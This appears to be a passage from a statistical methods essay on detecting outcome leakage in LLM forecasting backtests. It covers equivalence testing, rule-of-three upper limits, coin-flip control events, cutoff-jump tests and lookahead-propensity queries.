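Even a Bayes factor of 22 makes an effect more likely than not only if its prior probability was at least 4%. Wagenmakers and colleagues would therefore dismiss Study 2 whichever row they used. Suppose a tester saw the same numbers in an ordinary leak test and had given leakage a 10% chance beforehand. Using the third row, the tester would end at about even odds and should collect more data.

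Study 3 removes most of the disagreement. Its result is several thousand times as likely under chance as under 49.61%, the rate the study was designed to detect. A frequentist concludes that the effect failed to replicate, and a Bayesian who favoured the effect by 9 to 1 after Study 2 should now favour chance by a wide margin.

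## What a chance-level result rules out

Suppose a model correctly predicts exactly 500 of 1,000 fair coin flips. The tester has found no evidence of leakage, but if 2% of the outcomes had leaked to the model and it guessed the rest, it would still score 500 or lower 27% of the time. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) distinguishes "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference" and warns that researchers routinely report the first as the second. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all because a test had not reached significance.

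### An upper limit on the leak

To find which leaks a chance-level score rules out, the tester looks for those that would make so low a score surprising. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the hit rate at which a score this low or lower would occur only 5% of the time. For 500 hits in 1,000 flips, it is about 52.6%. For coin flips, the excess hit rate is half the leak fraction, so this limit corresponds to a leak fraction of about 5%. Any larger leak would have produced more than 500 hits at least 95% of the time.

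The same perfectly average score says very different things in tests of different sizes:

| Flips | Hits | Upper limit on the hit rate | Upper limit on the leak fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 69.8% | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 56.0% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 52.6% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50.8% | 1.7% |

The upper limit on the leak fraction also depends on the score. A model with 520 hits in 1,000 passes the leak test (p = 0.11), but its leak fraction could be as high as 9%. With 470 hits, the upper limit on the hit rate is 49.7%, which would imply a negative leak fraction. A leak fraction can't be negative, and a clean forecaster scores that low only about 3% of the time, so the tester should check such a low score for problems such as a reversed file.

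When a lucky hit is very unlikely, a forecaster may name the outcome of n draws and get none right. The 95% upper limit p on its hit rate then solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00, p is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody had a suspected side effect, because seeing no cases doesn't prove that the drug never causes one.

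If a forecaster gets no hits in 300 draws from a thousand possible outcomes, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the hit rate, and so on the leak fraction. Getting the same limit from coin flips would take about 27,000 flips, with exactly half of them predicted correctly. But a clean forecaster has a 26% chance of at least one lucky hit in 300 draws, and a single hit raises the limit to about 1.5%.

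The rule of three can also tighten the limit for coins if the model states probabilities. If it gives 0.5 for each of 1,000 coins, then it could predict, and would report, at most about 0.3% of the outcomes.

### Ruling out a leak of a chosen size

*Equivalence testing* reverses the usual null hypothesis. The tester chooses the smallest effect that would matter, assumes that the true effect is at least that large, and checks whether the data contradict this. The standard version, called *two one-sided tests*, tries to rule out effects above an upper bound with one test and effects below a lower bound with another. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds. Lakens notes that a researcher who cares about only one direction can use one bound. This suits a test for leakage, where only above-chance accuracy matters.

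Suppose the tester decides that a 10% leak would matter. It would produce a hit rate of 55%, so to rule it out she needs a score significantly below 55%. The next table compares this test with the ordinary leak test, both at the 5% level.

| Flips | Rules out a 10% leak | Shows some leakage | Scores in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97 hits or fewer | 113 or more | 98–112: neither |
| 1,000 | 523 or fewer | 527 or more | 524–526: neither |
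| 10,000 | 5,417 or fewer | 5,083 or more | 5,083–5,417: both |

With 200 flips, about 60% of forecasters with no leak get a score that neither shows a leak nor rules out a 10% one. With 1,000 flips, 93% of them score low enough to rule out a 10% leak. With 10,000, the test can clearly show a leak that is too small to matter by the tester's own standard.

The conclusion depends on the bound, so a tester who picks the bound after seeing the score can choose one that gives the conclusion she wants. Some fields have an outside standard. Patients with back pain, for example, begin to feel "slightly better" after an improvement of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*. Where no such standard exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. That is poor advice for a leak test, because twenty flips have 80%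 power only against leaks of about 60% or more, and a tester with twenty flips could therefore declare a 50% leak negligible. A better bound is the smallest leak that would change a conclusion, which is also the best guide to the size of the test.

### Null results without a known baseline

The calculations so far rely on knowing that a forecaster without leaked information gets half the coins right. Ordinary questions have no such baseline, and comparing scores before and after a training cutoff is a poor substitute. When Zhang and Stadie tried this check on outcomes that no model could have memorized, four of the five models failed. Relative to the crowd's forecasts, their Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.061 better on the older questions. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed only because its cutoff was so recent that its questions spanned just five months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all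 five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The check had mostly measured how long a period the questions covered. Passing it is also weak evidence that there was no leak, because a leak can offset a model's otherwise worse performance on the older questions.

One of their replacements tests for a sudden jump at the cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training text, but its memory of outcomes has to stop at the cutoff. They compared four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with two others with later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any of the four cutoffs.

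They published a *minimum detectable effect* with each null result, meaning the smallest true effect that the test would detect with a stated power. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is 2.8 standard errors. The estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to reach significance 80% of the time. For a one-sided test, the minimum is 2.5 standard errors, which corresponds to a leak fraction of about 8% with 1,000 coins. The minimum detectable effects for the four models ranged from 0.053 to 0.111 in Brier score, larger than the differences that decide many rankings.

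A detection floor is easy to misread as an upper limit. It describes the test before the data come in, while the limit depends on the result:

| Model | Estimated jump | 95% confidence interval | Detection floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

For Kimi-K2.6 the data exclude jumps well below the floor. For GPT-5.5 they don't even exclude jumps somewhat above it.

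ForecastBench keeps forecasts that older OpenAI models made before the events happened, so these forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. Relative to them, GPT-5.5's score jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The earlier comparison used models with January 2026 cutoffs, which could have memorized the same outcomes and so cancelled part of the leak's effect.

The 0.078 figure also needs some caution, because it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and dates at which nothing should have happened produced jumps of up to 0.048. When Zhang and Stadie planted a leak themselves, the jump was 0.052, although the average benefit per question was only 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more likely to answer "no" to everything. It then did worse on later questions, which widened the gap. Zhang and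 Stadie therefore describe the GPT-5.5 result as a footprint of contamination, not a measure of how much each forecast gained.

### Does a clean result on coins carry over?

Coins avoid the baseline problem, but nobody runs a forecasting benchmark to learn about coins. To say anything about the real questions, the tester needs an argument along these lines:

1. The forecaster knew at most 5% of the control outcomes.
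2. Leaks reach the real outcomes no more often than they reach the control outcomes.
3. The forecaster uses leaked information in the same way on both.
4. A leak of at most 5% could improve the score on the real questions only a little.
5. Therefore leakage explains little of the score on the real questions.

The 5% figure comes from the test and is sound if the draws were independent. The claim that a small leak has a small effect is mostly arithmetic, but it assumes that the leaked outcomes are about as hard to predict as the rest. If a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leakage, and leakage lets it predict a random 5% of the outcomes with certainty, its score improves by 0.01. If that 5% consists of events that happened but that it would otherwise have given a probability of 0.2, its score improves by 0.032.

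It is more doubtful that a model would use reported outcomes equally for coin tosses and elections. Every model's training text says that a fair coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and the model may give that figure even when the text also reported the toss. A question about an election has no such standard answer.

The weakest premise is that leaks reach both kinds of event equally. Newspapers report elections for months but hardly ever report coin flips. Zhang and Stadie showed that the premise can fail by comparing twin models, only one of which had read documents stating the outcomes. The leak improved the Brier score by 0.063 on questions with 64 such documents, but had no detectable effect on questions randomly assigned none (−0.003, 95% interval −0.025 to 0.017). Those questions resemble coin flips that nobody wrote about. A tester who used the questions without documents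 as controls would have found no leak, even though the model had read hundreds of other answers.

Continued training of one model is limited evidence, but the effect also depended on repetition in the Hubble models, which other researchers trained from scratch with benchmark questions inserted up to 256 times. Zhang and Stadie calculate that one copy raised the larger model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

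The amount of leakage can also differ between a model's memory and its search tool. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written explanations into single claims, dated each claim, and weighted it by its influence on the prediction. On 827 questions that resolved after all three models' cutoffs, claims dated after the permitted date carried 0.2% to 0.6% of the weight when the models had no search tool, and 17% to 19% when they had a date-filtered one. Coins that tested only memory would have missed nearly all of the leakage through search. The figures without search may be too low, because the method covers only what a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that models' reasoning almost never mentions later events.

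### A pull towards the truth

There is a further difference between coins and real questions, which Zhang and Stadie's formula for leakage helps to show. They treat a leak as a pull. If h is the forecast a model would make without the leak, Y the outcome, and w the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1, the model's forecast is

P = (1 − w)h + wY.

Its error is then (1 − w)(h − Y). Write b₀ for the clean Brier score, (h − Y)². The leaked score is (1 − w)²b₀, so the improvement is

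b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no memory of an event would have given it a probability of 0.3, and the event happened. Its Brier penalty, b₀, would be 0.49. A memory with a pull of 0.3 moves the forecast 30% of the way to the outcome. This raises the forecast only to 0.51 but removes 51% of the penalty, so faint memories can distort a backtest substantially.

Zhang and Stadie used the twins to test the formula. They estimated w from how far the informed twin's probabilities had moved, then predicted the improvement for each fifth of the questions, from easiest to hardest. At 16 and 64 documents, seven of the ten predictions fell within the confidence intervals. The largest error was on the hardest questions, where the pull was much weaker than average and the formula overestimated the improvement.

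For a fair coin, h is 1/2, so any pull toward the true outcome puts the forecast on the right side of 0.5. A pull of 0.02 produces forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49, which improve the Brier score by only 0.01 but get every flip right. Under this model of leakage, 500 hits in 1,000 flips limit the share of flips with any pull, however faint, to about 5%.

This null result is weaker than a literal reading of the formula implies. A model that habitually answers 0.52 for heads needs a pull of almost 0.04 towards the truth before its forecast favours tails on a coin that landed tails. More importantly, the formula leaves out misleading information, such as a rumour that is right 60% of the time and pulls the forecast the wrong way on the other 40% of coins.

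On real questions, a model's training data can also include later evidence without including the answer. For example, it may contain polls from the last month of a campaign but no report of the result. A fair coin toss has no equivalent, because no earlier news helps predict it. Control events can therefore test for leaked answers, but a chance-level result doesn't rule out leaked evidence.

The results from the twins are another hint that coin flips may understate leakage. Zhang and Stadie sorted their questions by how uncertain the crowd had been. In the most uncertain third, where questions were most like coin flips, 16 documents produced no improvement (−0.001, when the formula's prediction was 0.125). With 64 documents the improvement was 0.053, less than half the prediction.

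### Giving both kinds of outcome the same exposure

A tester can make the argument more credible by putting the control outcomes wherever the real ones are. How well this works depends on the route by which outcomes could reach the model.

Random control events work best when the real outcomes are private records. If those outcomes are in a database, the tester can add the coin-flip results to the same table, in the same column and under the same permissions. A model with access to the table will then have access to both, so chance-level accuracy on the coin flips is good evidence that it didn't have access to the real outcomes.

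For web search, the tester can publish the results of the draws on the kinds of page that report real outcomes, with matching dates, and check that the search engine has indexed them. The tester can instead use draws that the press already covers, such as large lotteries. Neither will get as much coverage as a war or an election, so the tester should compare the amount of coverage before drawing conclusions about the most heavily covered topics.

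Memory is the hardest route for outside testers to imitate, because only the developer controls the training text. A developer could repeat the twin experiment with documents about random draws, varying their number and using the same styles as Zhang and Stadie (news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes). This would show how many mentions of an outcome it takes before this model's answers reveal it.

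A deliberate leak makes a null result more convincing. If the tester reveals 10% of a separate set of coins through the search tool and the test detects the leak, a clean result on the remaining coins can't be due to a broken tool or a faulty scoring script. Zhang and Stadie did something similar with programming problems, where others had already documented contamination. They found jumps of 0.090 for GPT-4o and 0.095 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the models' own cutoffs. They say their best-powered tests on forecasting questions could have detected a leak of that size, but the comparison is loose because 0.09 is a share of problems solved in the programming test and a difference in Brier scores in the forecasting tests.

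### Asking about the real outcomes

The tester can also check directly whether the model remembers the real outcomes, without relying on the transfer argument. The query that produced the Kodak example does this by giving the model only a company and a date. Gao and colleagues call the combined probability of "up" and "down" the *lookahead propensity*. It is near 1 when the model answers "up" or "down" and near 0 when it answers "unknown".

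The results in Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, confirm that exposure differs greatly between kinds of event and between years. In 2020 the average was 0.88 for share prices but only 0.05 when the same model had to recall whether companies' capital spending had risen or fallen, so a clean result on capital spending would have been no guide to share prices. The average for share prices then fell to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023. Most of this decline came before the model's cutoff in December 2023, perhaps because people were still writing about recent events online. Control events from the last year before a cutoff could therefore look clean even if older outcomes leak heavily.

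Remembering an outcome is not the same as using it in a forecast, so the query needs a second step. Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, and fitted

return = β₁ × rating + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (rating × propensity) + error,

with adjustments for company and date. If β₃ is positive, the ratings predict better where the model remembers more, which suggests that memory feeds the forecasts. It was positive, at 3.6 times its standard error. One step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher where it was sure that it knew the direction.

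The paper repeats the analysis on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, and presents the loss of significance in β₃ as confirmation. This null result is close to worthless because the model almost always answered "unknown" in 2024, so the propensity hardly varied and no regression could have measured its effect. The "unknown" answers are the informative result. The ratings predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as in the earlier years (0.44 points per step against 0.21), so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested no leakage.

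A similar problem affects the claim that the model's recalled direction carries essentially no information about returns in the half of the data where the propensity is low. The estimate for that half was −0.16, with a standard error of about 0.48. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, the test could reliably detect only a coefficient of 1.35 or more, five times the estimate for the full sample.

The query also has limits. A model that answers "up" may be guessing, so the researchers checked the recalled directions against actual returns. A model that answers "unknown" may still use information from its training data when a headline cues it. And a share price, unlike a coin, has no exact chance of rising from which to calculate the false-alarm rate.

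The two methods work well together. A tester can ask the model the same kind of recall question about published coin tosses and about real outcomes, such as election results. If it answers "unknown" for the tosses but answers correctly about the elections, then leaks do not affect both equally, and its chance-level score on the tosses is no evidence that its election forecasts are free of leaks.
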